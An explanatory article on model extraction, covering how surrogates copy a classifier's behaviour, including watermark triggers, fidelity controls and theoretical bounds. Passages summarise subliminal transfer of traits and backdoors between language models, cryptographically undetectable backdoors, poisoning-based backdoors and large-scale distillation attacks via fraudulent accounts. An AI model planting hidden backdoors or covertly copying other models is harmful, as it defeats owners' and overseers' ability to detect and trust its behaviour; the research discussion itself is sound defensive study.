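# Copying a model's behaviour on special inputs without its training data

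## What is being copied, and what counts as shared data

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by training a second model to reproduce its outputs. The copier sends inputs to the original model and records its outputs, without seeing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its training data. This often works well on everyday inputs. It is much less settled whether the copy also matches the original on a small set of unusual inputs that the copier never sent and may not know about, especially when the copier's data look nothing like the original training data.

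Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. A classifier assigns an input $x$ to one of $K$ classes. A neural network does so by computing a score $z_j$ for each class and turning the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $\sigma_j(z) = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The class with the highest probability is the label. If a picture of a frog is gradually blended into a picture of a bird, the label switches somewhere along the way. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs where the label switches, and an input's *margin* is how far one can change it before its label switches. A copy rarely gets the boundary exactly right, and a small shift in the boundary can change an input's label only if its margin is narrow.

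The original model is called the target, victim, oracle or *source model*, and the copy is called the substitute, knockoff, student or *surrogate*. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) collected these terms in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*. Engineers who compress their own large model into a smaller one follow much the same procedure, but they call it distillation and call the two models the teacher and the student.

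### Training on another model's answers

The copier first picks a *query set* and sends it to the source model. What comes back varies. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, distinguish the *hard label*, which is only the winning class, from the *soft label*, which is the full list of class probabilities. Write $f(x)$ for the source model's probabilities and $g(x)$ for the surrogate's. Training then adjusts the surrogate's weights to make this loss small over the queries $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

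$$L(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i)\,\|\,g(x_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are equal. Suppose the source model gives an image 0.7 for frog, 0.2 for bird and 0.1 for truck, and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss on that image is about 0.085. A hard label replaces the source model's probabilities with 1, 0 and 0, which discards the information that bird was twice as likely as truck. The loss becomes $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69, and training pushes the surrogate towards complete certainty in "frog". Many copiers also divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax, which flattens the probabilities and gives the unlikely classes more weight in the loss.

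This loss uses neither the true labels nor any input outside the query set. On inputs outside that set, the surrogate's labels depend on how its architecture and training extend the fit, though for very simple classifiers one can work out exactly what the answers to the queries do not determine.

The usual measure of success is *fidelity*, the share of $N$ test inputs on which the two models give the same label:

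$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_j g(x_i)_j = \arg\max_j f(x_i)_j\big].$$

Fidelity differs from accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, because a faithful copy repeats the source model's mistakes. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits, which reached 84 to 86% accuracy on test digits. An identical network was then trained on the first one's answers to a far larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough queries, the two agreed on over 99% of test digits. The source model was wrong on roughly one digit in seven, so the copy must have picked up nearly all of its errors. On a harder task, classifying photographs into a hundred classes, the same team could not get a copy of a single larger network to agree with it more than 80% of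 the time, even with identical architectures.

### Who wants to know

Owners of expensive models have the most obvious interest in knowing whether their models have been copied. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three AI laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its language model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory about copying on this scale, which names six companies based in China. Prevention has since improved. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that the amount of harvested data fell by around 90 to 99%. Once a copy exists, however, the owner needs proof, and *special inputs* are one way to get it.

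An owner can plant special inputs in a model through training. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018), the owner picks a secret *trigger set* of inputs, gives each a wrong label (often a random one), and trains the model to output those labels while staying accurate on everything else. Another model's *trigger accuracy* is the share of the trigger set on which it gives the planted labels. An owner can also find special inputs in a finished model without retraining it, typically by altering an ordinary image slightly until the source model's label changes. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls the planted kind a watermark and the found kind a fingerprint. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) refines fingerprinting with *conferrable* examples, which are altered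 images that fool the source model and its surrogates but not models trained separately.

Other people ask the question because they worry about what a copy inherits. The best-known case is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues first showed in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure: researchers give a teacher language model a trait, such as a love of cats, fine-tune a student on the teacher's responses to unrelated queries, and then question the student about cats. Sometimes the student has the trait too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that training data can look harmless to a reader and still produce unintended behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that earlier work found that backdoors and capabilities also pass on this way, and that the effect depends on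 the teacher and student sharing a base model. Anthropic has the opposite worry, and expects illicit copies to lose the original's safeguards.

### Four levels of data overlap

Experiments on this question rely on a few public image collections. Of the 47 papers in their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues count 38 that use CIFAR-10, 21 MNIST, 18 Fashion-MNIST, 15 SVHN and 8 CIFAR-100.

- **CIFAR-10** has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
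- **CIFAR-100** has the same format and size but a hundred narrower classes.
- **SVHN** (Street View House Numbers) has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images of digits, cropped from colour photographs of house numbers.
- **MNIST** has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in greyscale.
- **Fashion-MNIST** copies MNIST's format but shows ten types of clothing, shoes and bags.

*Data overlap* is how far the query set resembles the source model's training data. Take a source model trained on one half of CIFAR-10:

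| Data overlap | What the copier sends |
|---|---|
| The same examples | The half that the source model learned from |
| New examples of the same kind | The other half |
| A different kind of real image | House numbers from SVHN |
| Synthetic or random inputs | Pictures from an image generator, or random pixels |

"Training data" here means the data for the ordinary task. A planted trigger set is also used in training, but its examples count as special inputs.

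Shared data has no clear boundary, and researchers define it differently. Oliynyk and colleagues put the model's training examples and new examples of the same kind into one category because both come from the same distribution. They also recognise an in-between case, images that share the task's subject but come from another source, such as house numbers sent to a classifier of handwritten digits. Synthetic inputs are also hard to classify, because many image generators were trained on real pictures. A copier who queries only generated images may be using real data indirectly.

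Merging the top two rows hides a difference in fidelity. Stanton and colleagues split CIFAR-100's training images in two, trained source models on one half, and then trained copies using one half or the other. Copies made with unseen images had higher fidelity but lower accuracy than copies made with the source model's own training images. Using both halves gave the best result, about 85% agreement. Unseen images may give higher fidelity because large networks fit their own training images almost perfectly and with great confidence, so soft labels on those images add little to hard ones.

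### How close the special inputs lie to the queries

Data overlap compares the copier's queries with the training data and doesn't involve the special inputs. How close those inputs are to any of the queries also matters, and one can measure this closeness in pixels or in the features a network computes before producing its answer.

The two relations are easy to confuse because they often occur together. If the queries resemble the training data, and the special inputs are training images with small changes, then the special inputs are also close to the queries. Watermark designers have made use of this. *T2S* (2026) recounts that early schemes used triggers unrelated to the task, and that some later ones moved the triggers closer to the training data so that the watermark would survive copying.

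*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) reports copying models using queries of the same kind as the training data but far from the triggers. On four datasets, the surrogates agreed closely with the source model on ordinary inputs, but their trigger matches fell to chance level every time. The trigger behaviour therefore did not transfer, despite the high overlap between the queries and the training data.

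In the reverse case, an owner might train a clothing classifier on Fashion-MNIST and plant a few handwritten digits as triggers, each with an arbitrary clothing label. A copier who queries the model only with MNIST digits uses none of the clothing data, but the queries are similar to the triggers. Whether the copy learns the planted labels then depends partly on each trigger's margin, which is how much an input can differ from the trigger and still get the planted label from the source model.

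Even complete overlap in training data does not ensure that a copy matches the source model on other inputs. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, gave the copier every advantage on Fashion-MNIST, including the source model's exact training set. Fidelity was about 93% on test images, but only 59 to 66% on random pixels and 65 to 74% on test images altered by up to a tenth of the brightness range in the direction that most misleads the source model. Those altered images are close to the queries in pixels, so distance cannot fully explain the drop. The alteration also pushes them towards or across a decision boundary, where a small error in the copy changes the label.

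### Why agreement needs a control

A fidelity of 93% sounds like proof of copying. It proves very little by itself, since two models that are both usually right will usually agree. If two models have accuracies $m$ and $p$ and their errors fall independently, they are both right or both wrong on a share

$$mp + (1-m)(1-p)$$

of inputs. At 95% accuracy each, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, that comes to 90.5%. (Two wrong answers count as agreement here even when the wrong labels differ, but at this accuracy the effect is tiny.)

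*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, includes Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (a-e)/(1-e)$, which corrects the observed agreement $a$ for the agreement $e$ expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. This corrects too little, because separately trained networks do not err independently: they make mistakes on the same blurry or ambiguous images. In *FlowGenesis* (2026), networks trained on Fashion-MNIST from different random seeds gave the same prediction on about 90 to 91.5% of images. Jagielski and colleagues got 93% from actual copies on the same benchmark. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but copying seems to account for only two or three points of that 93%.

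Measuring what was copied therefore requires *independent models*, trained without any answers from the source model. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, by Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, compared whole regions around CIFAR-10 images instead of single images. Separately trained networks of the same architecture gave the same label at about 67 to 87% of the points sampled, depending on the architecture and training method. In almost every pairing, distilled students matched their teachers more closely than ordinarily trained networks with the same architecture and starting weights did. This is evidence that something about the decision boundary passed from teacher to student. Stanton and colleagues used a stricter control, a second student trained by the same procedure on an unrelated teacher's answers. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own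 student did.

The baseline on special inputs can be almost anything. With ten classes and random planted labels, an unrelated model matches 5 triggers out of 50 on average and gets more than 10 only about one time in a hundred. For fingerprints the baseline may be close to zero because separately trained models tend to keep the altered image's original label, as Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *IrisFP*. It can also be very high. Liu and colleagues built trigger sets from altered images that fool many models at once, and with them got independent models wrongly flagged as stolen, including the one behind Amazon's Rekognition service. Somepalli and colleagues found that decision regions are large and smooth far from real pictures, so agreement between two models on a thousand noise images may be little more evidence than agreement on one.

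The owner still has to decide how much agreement is enough to indicate copying. Liu and colleagues describe three ways to set the threshold: the highest trigger accuracy among independent models, the lowest among known copies, or an average over both groups. A stricter threshold leads to fewer false accusations but more missed copies, and *LiteGuard* (2026) describes this trade-off as inherent to ownership tests. All three thresholds depend on the choice of comparison models. If the independent models differ from the suspect in architecture or training data, a gap in trigger accuracy may come from that difference rather than from copying.

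## A simple classifier copied from its labels

In this example, the source model takes a single number between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 above 0.5 and 0 below, except from 0.90 to 0.91, where it outputs 0. The numbers in that interval are the special inputs. The copier sees only hard labels and doesn't know that there is an exception.

### What the answers settle and what they leave open

The ordinary boundary is easy to find, because it must lie between two neighbouring queries with different answers. With 200 queries drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the gap around 0.5 is about 0.01 wide on average. A copier who queries the middle of the remaining gap each time can narrow it to about 0.001 with ten queries. None of those ten falls near the exception, so the answers would be the same if the source model had no exception.

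The copier needs broad coverage to find the exception. A query drawn uniformly at random misses it with probability 0.99, so $n$ independent queries all miss it with probability $0.99^n$. This probability is about 0.37 for 100 queries and 0.13 for 200, and it first falls below 1% at 459. If the copier only sends numbers from [0, 0.8], it will miss the exception even with a million queries.

If the copier queries only inputs from [0, 0.8], every rule for inputs above 0.8 fits the answers equally well. One surrogate might answer 1 everywhere above 0.5. It gets every special input wrong but has 99% fidelity on uniform test inputs. Another might answer 1 between 0.5 and 0.8 and 0 above 0.8. It gets every special input right but has only 81% fidelity. Both reproduce the copier's data perfectly, so the second matches on the special inputs by accident. This is another reason to compare any such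 match with independent models.

Queries that land in the special interval don't help a surrogate that is too simple to represent it. Suppose the surrogate is a single threshold and about 2 of the 200 uniform queries land in the interval. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.91 would correct those two answers but make about 80 others wrong, so training leaves it near 0.5. The surrogate again has 99% fidelity but matches the original model on none of the special inputs.

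A more flexible surrogate can reproduce the exception. Suppose one query falls in the special interval, at 0.904, and the nearest queries on either side are at 0.893 and 0.915. A surrogate that gives each input the answer of its nearest query will then answer 0 from 0.8985 to 0.9095, which covers 95% of the special interval. Large neural networks have this flexibility, so the usual obstacle for them is that too few queries land on the special inputs.

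Soft labels would help only if the exception affected the source model's probabilities outside its own interval. If the probability for class 1 began to fall at 0.88, a query at 0.89 would reveal it, but queries below 0.8 still would not.

### From average agreement to agreement on a small set

The example is an instance of a general bound. Let $Q$ be the distribution from which the copier draws queries, $S$ the set of special inputs, and $D$ the set of inputs on which source model and surrogate disagree. Suppose they disagree on a share $\varepsilon = Q(D)$ of new inputs from $Q$. The part of $D$ inside $S$ can't be larger than the whole of $D$, so the share of $S$ on which the models disagree satisfies

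$$Q(D \mid S) = \frac{Q(D \cap S)}{Q(S)} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{Q(S)}.$$

With uniform queries and a threshold surrogate, $\varepsilon$ and $Q(S)$ are both 0.01. The bound on disagreement over the special inputs is therefore 1, and the surrogate does disagree on all of them. No better bound is possible without further assumptions. To guarantee 90% agreement on the special inputs, the surrogate would need 99.9% fidelity overall. Jagielski and colleagues measured 93% fidelity on Fashion-MNIST. At that level, a copy could disagree with the original on every input in a set that makes up 7% or less of the test distribution, and trigger sets are usually far smaller than that.

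Special inputs often have a distribution $P$ of their own. If $P$ and $Q$ have densities $p$ and $q$, then

$$P(D) = \int_D \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, q(x)\, dx \le M\varepsilon, \qquad M = \sup_x \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

For special inputs spread evenly over the interval, $p$ is 100 and $q$ is 1, so $M$ is 100 and the bound is the same as before. If a copier happened to send a tenth of all queries to the interval, $M$ would fall to 10, and 99% fidelity on that query distribution would guarantee 90% agreement on the special inputs. If the queries come from [0, 0.8], $q$ is zero on the interval, so $M$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

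Statisticians face a similar problem when they correct a biased sample. *Advanced Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Mohri, lists two conditions for this correction. The correct labels must follow the same rule in the sample's distribution and the target distribution, and one of these distributions must be able to produce every input that the other can. Copying a model meets the first condition because the source model labels every input, but queries unrelated to the special inputs violate the second.

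Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound that can survive this. Let $H$ be a class of classifiers that contains both the source model $f$ and the surrogate $g$. Then

$$\big|P(f \ne g) - Q(f \ne g)\big| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(Q, P),$$

$$d_{H\Delta H}(Q,P) = 2 \sup_{h, h' \in H} \big|Q(h \ne h') - P(h \ne h')\big|.$$

This follows from the definition, because the supremum is taken over all pairs of classifiers in $H$, including $f$ and $g$. The distance $d_{H\Delta H}$ lies between 0 and 2. It can be small even when $P$ and $Q$ never produce the same input, as long as every pair of classifiers in $H$ disagrees about equally often under both.

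For thresholds and queries from [0, 0.8] it is as large as it can be, because thresholds at 0.85 and 0.95 agree on every query and disagree on every special input. The source model with its exception isn't a threshold, and for such cases Ben-David and colleagues add a term $\lambda$, the smallest total error that a single classifier in $H$ can have on the two distributions. With uniform queries $\lambda$ is 0.40, because a threshold that gets the special interval right must get everything from 0.5 to 0.9 wrong.

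One can estimate this kind of distance without labels by training a classifier to tell inputs from $P$ and $Q$ apart. The better the classifier does, the larger the distance. An ordinary network should easily separate house numbers from photographs of animals, so a copier who queries a CIFAR-10 model with SVHN images can expect no useful guarantee from this bound.

Copying can succeed even when the bound is useless. Suppose $H$ contains only thresholds between 0 and 0.8. All of them answer 1 on inputs from 0.90 to 0.91, so any two agree completely there. But the thresholds at 0 and 0.8 disagree on every query, so the distance is still 2 and the bound is useless.

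In regions the copier can never query, the source model's answers alone don't guarantee that the copy will agree with it. Any agreement there comes from the learner's own tendencies. A threshold learner and a nearest-query learner both continue their last answer to the right, and both would be correct on 95% of the inputs above 0.8. So would an independent model of the same type, trained on true labels below 0.8. These tendencies can be strong. Copiers have had success with pictures unrelated to the source model's task, and a surrogate that starts from the source model's initial weights can pick up behaviour even from noise.

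### When distant queries are informative

Whether distant queries help depends on whether the same parameters govern both regions. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a classifier that takes two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and has the boundary $y = \alpha x$ with $\alpha = 1$. The task's data have $x$ between 20 and 80. Inputs outside that range are outside the task's distribution, and their labels don't matter for the task.

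| Boundary outside the task's distribution | Unknown parameters | Queries needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| The same line $y = \alpha x$ | 1 | 2 |
| One separate line on each side | 5 | 6 |
| Two separate lines on each side | 9 | 10 |

When the classifier's boundary is a single line, queries from outside the task's distribution work as well as queries from inside it. Suppose $y$ is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the copier queries only where $x$ is above 80 and ends up with a slope slightly too low. If the surrogate disagrees with the source model on 1% of inputs in that region, it disagrees on only about 0.56% of inputs in the task's own region, even though the two regions don't overlap.

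The separate lines change nothing inside the task's distribution, but the classifier takes more queries to copy because the copier doesn't know where the task's region is and has to learn the whole boundary. (The query numbers are counts of unknowns. An accurate copy takes more queries, since a hard label only gives the side of the boundary a point is on.) Shafran and colleagues conclude that a copier needs either prior knowledge of the data or a very large number of queries. They estimate that one random image in ten million falls inside the task's distribution for CIFAR-10 classifiers. For MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the estimate is one random text in ten thousand.

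They study the ordinary task, but the same reasoning applies to special inputs. If the source model's answers on them depend on parameters that also shape its answers to the queries, then queries far from the special inputs can still copy the behaviour. The exception at 0.90 depends on two parameters of its own, its endpoints, which queries elsewhere don't reveal. Neural networks fall between these cases because most of their weights contribute to many answers, so only experiments can show how much a given planted behaviour depends on weights shared with the rest of the model.

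### Many surrogates with the same fidelity

In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (June 2026), Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji measured how much freedom the answers leave in practice. They trained each source model on 60% of a dataset, queried it with another 20% and tested on the rest, so the queries were new examples of the same kind as the training data. They made one surrogate with each of two copying methods, then produced variants of each by dropout, which switches off a small random share of a network's units. They drew 5,000 variants, or 500 for a text task, at each of ten dropout rates from 1% to 10%.

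They compared these variants with a reference model in two ways. *Ambiguity* is the share of inputs on which at least one variant disagrees with the reference. *Discrepancy* is the share of inputs on which the single most deviant variant disagrees. The results for three tasks on US census data, at dropout rates up to 3%, were:

| Task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 20–74% | 8–10% |
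| Employed | 28–65% | 3.8–5% |
| Same home as a year ago | 40–100% | close to 0 |

With one copying method, fidelity to the source model stayed above 91% on all three tasks at every dropout rate. With the other, it stayed above 94% on two tasks and mostly above 85% on income. On chest X-rays, fidelity was about 96% with both methods, yet ambiguity rose from around 30% to over 70% as the dropout rate increased. On sentences from financial news, fidelity stayed between 92 and 95%, while ambiguity reached 87% with one method and 77% with the other.

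The ambiguity figures exaggerate how much the models disagree, because an input counts as ambiguous if even one of the 5,000 variants disagrees. If each variant flipped a random 0.1% of inputs, ambiguity would reach 99% while discrepancy stayed tiny, and the third row of the table looks similar. Discrepancy is better evidence. On the income task, two models from the same high-fidelity set can give different answers for up to a tenth of the people, and average fidelity doesn't show which people.

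The variants are also slightly altered versions of one surrogate, which has the same architecture as the source model. Baltz and colleagues expect that a wider search would find more variety. They did not test special inputs.

Copies trained from scratch also differ from the source model. In a Fashion-MNIST experiment, Jagielski and colleagues found that also giving the copy the source model's initial weights and order of training examples barely raised agreement on test images, even though the only randomness left came from the graphics processor's arithmetic. Copies agreed with the source model most often on images that were typical of their class. This is discouraging for copying behaviour on special inputs, which are often untypical by design.

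### Full recovery and complete concealment

A copier can sometimes work out a network's weights directly instead of training a surrogate on its answers. An exact reconstruction matches the source model on every input, including special inputs that nobody queried, and the queries need not resemble the training data. Most of the results concern ReLU networks, whose units output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) proves that a copier who sees numerical outputs can recover networks with one hidden layer, and many with two, in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. The proof assumes that the weights are in general position, or free of exact coincidences. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer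 ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) drops that condition for one hidden layer, but guarantees only a small average error on inputs from a Gaussian distribution. A copy could meet that guarantee, or reach 99% fidelity, and still be wrong on a small set of special inputs.

Using only hard labels, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, extracted a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters by studying the shape of its decision boundary. Their method can't find a neuron that doesn't affect that boundary. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, pointed out that it also struggles with neurons that are almost always active, because in deep networks it can take exponentially many queries to see one switch off. Their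 remedy reproduces the source model's outputs as long as these neurons stay in their usual state, so it would probably miss a neuron that changes state only on special inputs.

Experiments lag well behind the theorems. Carlini and colleagues read some of the trained network's internal values in theirs. Ito, Miura and Todo gave the first demonstration on trained deep networks using only labels in September 2026, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They copied digit and clothing classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, assuming a fully connected ReLU network, a known architecture, high-precision arithmetic and freedom to send any real-valued input. Agreement exceeded 98% on random Gaussian inputs, but the copies could still differ from the originals on a small set of inputs. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction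 meets Distillation*, had access to the gradients and internal values of two CIFAR-10 networks, yet their reconstructions agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs.

Some behaviour is too rare for any querying strategy to find. Jagielski and colleagues proved this for small networks whose output is zero except inside a box that restricts $k$ of the input features. If each feature can take $p$ values, the box could be in any of $p^k$ places, and a query that returns zero rules out only one of them, so in the worst case a copier needs about $p^k$ queries. With 256 brightness levels and a box that restricts ten pixels, that is about $10^{24}$ queries. This is the interval example in many dimensions, where covering the whole input space is infeasible.

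Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that someone can hide behaviour even when special inputs lie close to every ordinary input. They assume, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. For every training procedure, a dishonest trainer can then produce a classifier and a secret key that lets its holder flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing that input slightly. Without the key, a polynomial-time algorithm that can only query the classifier has at most a negligible chance of telling it from an ordinarily trained one, or of finding an input on which it differs from the original. Seeing altered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones.

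A copier without the key will therefore almost certainly receive the same answers as the clean classifier would give, however much the data overlap. A surrogate trained only on those answers is a copy of the clean classifier. This doesn't contradict the recovery results, which assume that queries can reveal every neuron that matters, because a dishonest trainer can build a network that violates this assumption.

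Ordinary training on labelled examples can't produce this kind of concealment. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a trainer who installs a rule for recognising triggers only through the labels of training examples. Anyone with as many labelled examples from the same distribution could learn the rule by running the same training. In experiments on four language models, a simple secret rule was learnable for both the attacker who planted it and a defender who tried to reconstruct it. When the rule was a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

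Kaneko assumes, however, that the defender already has labelled triggers. A copier has none if the owner keeps the trigger set secret, and may not find the triggers simply because they are rare. This is a disadvantage for an owner who wants copies to inherit them.

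## Copying ordinary image classification with unrelated images

Querying a model with unrelated images may reveal something about how it classifies ordinary ones, because that behaviour shapes its output on nearly every input. A planted trigger affects so few inputs that it can stay hidden. Experiments on ordinary images therefore give a baseline for the harder cases with special inputs.

Most of these experiments report the surrogate's accuracy, not its fidelity. If a surrogate learns only from the source model's answers, accuracy above chance is evidence of copying even without an independent model for comparison, because the surrogate has no other way to learn which of its outputs means "frog". Accuracy also limits fidelity. If source model and surrogate have accuracies $m$ and $p$, both are right on at least $m+p-1$ of the inputs, and exactly one is right on at least $|m-p|$ of them,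 so

$$m+p-1 \;\le\; \text{Fidelity} \;\le\; 1-|m-p|.$$

A source model with 95.5% accuracy and a surrogate with 88.1% therefore agree on between 83.6% and 92.6% of test images.

### A digit missing from the queries

The mildest test removes one class from the queries. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a large network on all 60,000 MNIST training digits, and it made 67 errors on the 10,000 test digits. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from the true labels alone, but 74 when it also learned to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20.

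They then left every 3 out of the query set. The surrogate made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test 3s, so it recognised about 87% of the 3s without having trained on one. Most of its errors occurred because the bias for 3, a constant that the network adds to that class's score, was much too low. Training had left it too low because no training example had the label 3. Raising the bias by 3.5 multiplies the odds of "3" against any other digit by about 33. This correction reduced errors on 3s from 133 to 14, so the surrogate got 98.6% of them right, but errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95.

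Hinton and colleagues chose 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test set, which contains 3s. A copier with no 3s couldn't choose the value this way, so 87% is the fairer measure of what it can achieve with the queries alone.

The information about 3s comes from the soft labels on other digits. For one handwritten 2, the large network might give a 3 a probability of $10^{-6}$ and a 7 a probability of $10^{-9}$, while for another 2 the two values are swapped. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s, but they are too small to affect the loss much. A temperature of 20 raises each probability to the power 1/20 before rescaling, which turns the ratio $1 : 10^{-6} : 10^{-9}$ into about $1 : 0.50 : 0.35$. The surrogate can then learn something about 3s from every 2. Hard labels on the other digits would contain no information about 3s, so nothing would train the surrogate to output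 that digit.

In a harsher version, the query set contained only 7s and 8s. The surrogate got 47.3% of test digits wrong, but only 13.2% after the researchers lowered the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6, a correction they again tuned on the test set. The surrogate therefore learned a good deal about the other eight digits from queries showing only two. Digits share strokes and curves, which helps, but an arbitrary planted label may have no such connection to the queries.

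### Photographs of other things

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) went much further and used images that left out most or all of the source model's classes. They trained four source models and queried each with 60,000 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet or OpenImages, two large general collections. The source models returned soft labels. For comparison, they also made copies using the source models' own training images.

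| Task | Source model's accuracy | Share of its classes also in ImageNet | Copy from ImageNet | Copy from OpenImages | Copy from its own training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 42% | 75.4% | 73.6% | 82.6% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 1% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 70.3% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 15% | 66.5% | 69.9% | 74.4% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 0% | 47.7% | 47.0% | 54.3% |

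The bird result is the most striking because ImageNet has almost none of the 200 species as classes, yet the copy made with ImageNet photographs was only about two points worse than the one made with bird photographs. It helped that there were ten times as many ImageNet queries. The eye-disease copy is weaker than its 82% of the source model's accuracy suggests, because guessing would score 20% on that test set. The copy retains only about 73% of the source model's advantage over guessing.

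Counting shared class names also understates how similar the images are. In a second version of the method, an algorithm learned which ImageNet categories made the best queries. For the bird classifier, it chose mostly birds and other animals, so the queries were still largely pictures of birds, though of the wrong species.

### Did the early successes depend on hidden overlap?

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models: Real Threat or Boogeyman?* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues tested how far these results depend on favourable conditions. They first repeated the method with 100,000 ImageNet photographs. Copies reached 97% of the source model's accuracy on objects and 91% on birds, but only 75% on eye disease. On two new tasks, the figures were 93% for CIFAR-10 and 97% for a set of 43 traffic signs.

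Pretraining was one favourable condition in *Knockoff Nets*. The source model and surrogate both started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the copier then queried the source model with ImageNet pictures. When Atli and colleagues replaced the source models with small networks trained from scratch, the traffic-sign copy reached only 54.5% accuracy against the source model's 91.5%, and the CIFAR-10 copy 61.4% against 84.5%. The new source models also had different architectures, so pretraining may not explain the whole drop. But architecture probably isn't the main reason, because with pretrained source models, giving the surrogate a different pretrained architecture lowered its accuracy by only about five points on each task.

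More surprisingly, they found that similarity between the copier's queries and the source model's data did not determine success. They trained a detector to separate the two sets of images, which is the label-free way of estimating the distance between two distributions. The detector did little better than guessing on the object classifier, whose photographs look much like ImageNet's, but it was right 96% of the time for CIFAR-10 and 99% of the time for traffic signs and eye scans. The traffic-sign classifier was still as easy to copy as the object classifier.

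Some unrelated collections work poorly, however. When Atli and colleagues sent retina scans to the other four source models, the copies reached only 3.9 to 41.9% accuracy. Retina scans look similar to one another, so a classifier of birds or traffic signs probably gives a narrow range of answers to them.

A copy can also be less accurate on classes that the source model rarely assigns to the queries. The CIFAR-10 source model rarely labelled ImageNet queries "deer" or "horse", and the copy was least accurate on those two classes. Its accuracy on horses was 79%, compared with 96% for the source model, while its accuracy on cars was 95%, compared with 97%. A copy can therefore do well on average and still be much less accurate on a particular subset, even among ordinary images.

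Atli and colleagues still considered copying a threat. They expected a realistic copier to know the source model's task and collect suitable images, which would make the copying effective and almost impossible to detect.

### Similar images, varied images and easy tasks

In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) held the source model fixed and changed only the queries. Their CIFAR-10 source model had 95.5% accuracy. Queries from CIFAR-100, which comes from the same larger collection of small photographs as CIFAR-10, gave a surrogate with 93.5%. House numbers from SVHN gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits from MNIST at most 37.2%. Blending growing proportions of SVHN or MNIST images with CIFAR-10 images also lowered the surrogate's accuracy. These results suggest that the surrogate's accuracy depends heavily on how similar the query images are to CIFAR-10.

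But when Truong and colleagues copied an SVHN source model using random inputs, the surrogate reached over 84% accuracy on real house numbers. They concluded that a copier needs similar images for complex tasks, but not for simple ones such as reading digits.

*MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) compared four tasks. Its surrogates started from random weights, so shared pretraining can't explain the results. The last column gives results for images from a generator trained during the copying.

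| Source model | Its accuracy | Queries from another dataset | Random pixels | Generated queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.3% | 92.8% (CIFAR-10) | 77.7% | 94.3% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 89.9% (CIFAR-10) | 18.6% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 82.6% (CIFAR-100) | 10.0% | 89.9% |
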